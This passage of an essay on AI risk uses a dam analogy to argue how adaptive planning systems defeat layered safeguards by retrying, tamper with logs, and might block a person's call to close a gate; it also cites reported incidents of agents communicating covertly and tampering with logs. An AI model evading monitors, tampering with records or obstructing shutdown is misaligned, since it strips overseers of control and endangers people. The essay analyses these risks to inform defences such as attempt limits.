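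They see more hope in the earlier checkpoint, where people can choose not to build the system. This requires people to recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to proceed. Neither is certain, since models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in 2023.

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and switch off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues note that he has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. The incidents of 2026 suggest that people do notice what AI systems are doing, but may notice too late for a checkpoint to be useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the open-source maintainer caught the malicious code in time, but the OpenAI agents used their message board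 for about a week.

Late noticing may be a human failing, but to correct the right failings at the dam, somebody has to study how the controller behaves when they occur. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a sceptical argument that humans are the real problem, because AI can endanger humanity only through human frailty, and that people should therefore work on the frailty instead. They answer that if every careless decision counts as frailty, the same is true of every technology, and the argument no longer tells anyone what to do.

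### What agency adds

Step 1 is false of threats in general. Influenza kills people without having aims, and the floodgate controller did the same when its sensor failed.

Still, it matters whether a dangerous system adapts, because adaptation changes how well safeguards work. Suppose the dam has two safeguards against wrong commands, and each lets through one wrong command in a hundred. If they fail independently, a stray command from a fault gets past both only once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a planning program has the gate's opening as a step towards its goal. It gets 100 different attempts at the first safeguard and, if it gets through, 100 at the second. Its chance of passing each one is

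1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so its chance of passing both is about 40 per cent. The engineers haven't changed the safeguards. The calculation assumes that every attempt has a fresh one-in-a-hundred chance, so a program that sent the same blocked command 100 times would gain nothing. A limit on the number of attempts, or an alarm after the third, would therefore protect the village much better against the planner than a slightly stronger lock.

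Adaptation alone doesn't require an agent in any demanding sense. Influenza evolves in ways that make last year's vaccine less effective, although no virus particle is trying to evade it. But evolution's failures have to happen in the world, where doctors can observe them, while a planner can test many attempts in a model and carry out only the one that looked best. A planner can also interfere with the records people use to check on it, whereas a rusting valve gets no harder to inspect as it becomes more dangerous. According to Greenblatt, the agents in July tried to tamper with logs.

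So the agency that matters most for safety is the modest kind that Kenton and colleagues test for, in which a system would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. It requires neither consciousness nor a self-made body. Cronin calls it a category error to say that AI systems make decisions. He may be right about some richer notion of a decision, but that would not make such a system any easier to stop.

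Searle had a point that real malice would add something to the threat. If a planner lowers the reservoir to protect its score, the man downstream is in danger only while he is in the water's path. He can walk up the bank, and the program won't pursue him because his death was never part of its plan. A saboteur who wanted him dead would. Malice also gives people other ways to respond, since they can sometimes bargain with an enemy or frighten him off, but can't do either with a flood.

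A system without malice can fall between these two cases. If the man climbs the bank and phones the operator to have the gate closed, he becomes an obstacle to the planner's goal. A sufficiently capable planner might block the call without having any feelings about him, whereas a faulty controller wouldn't react to it.
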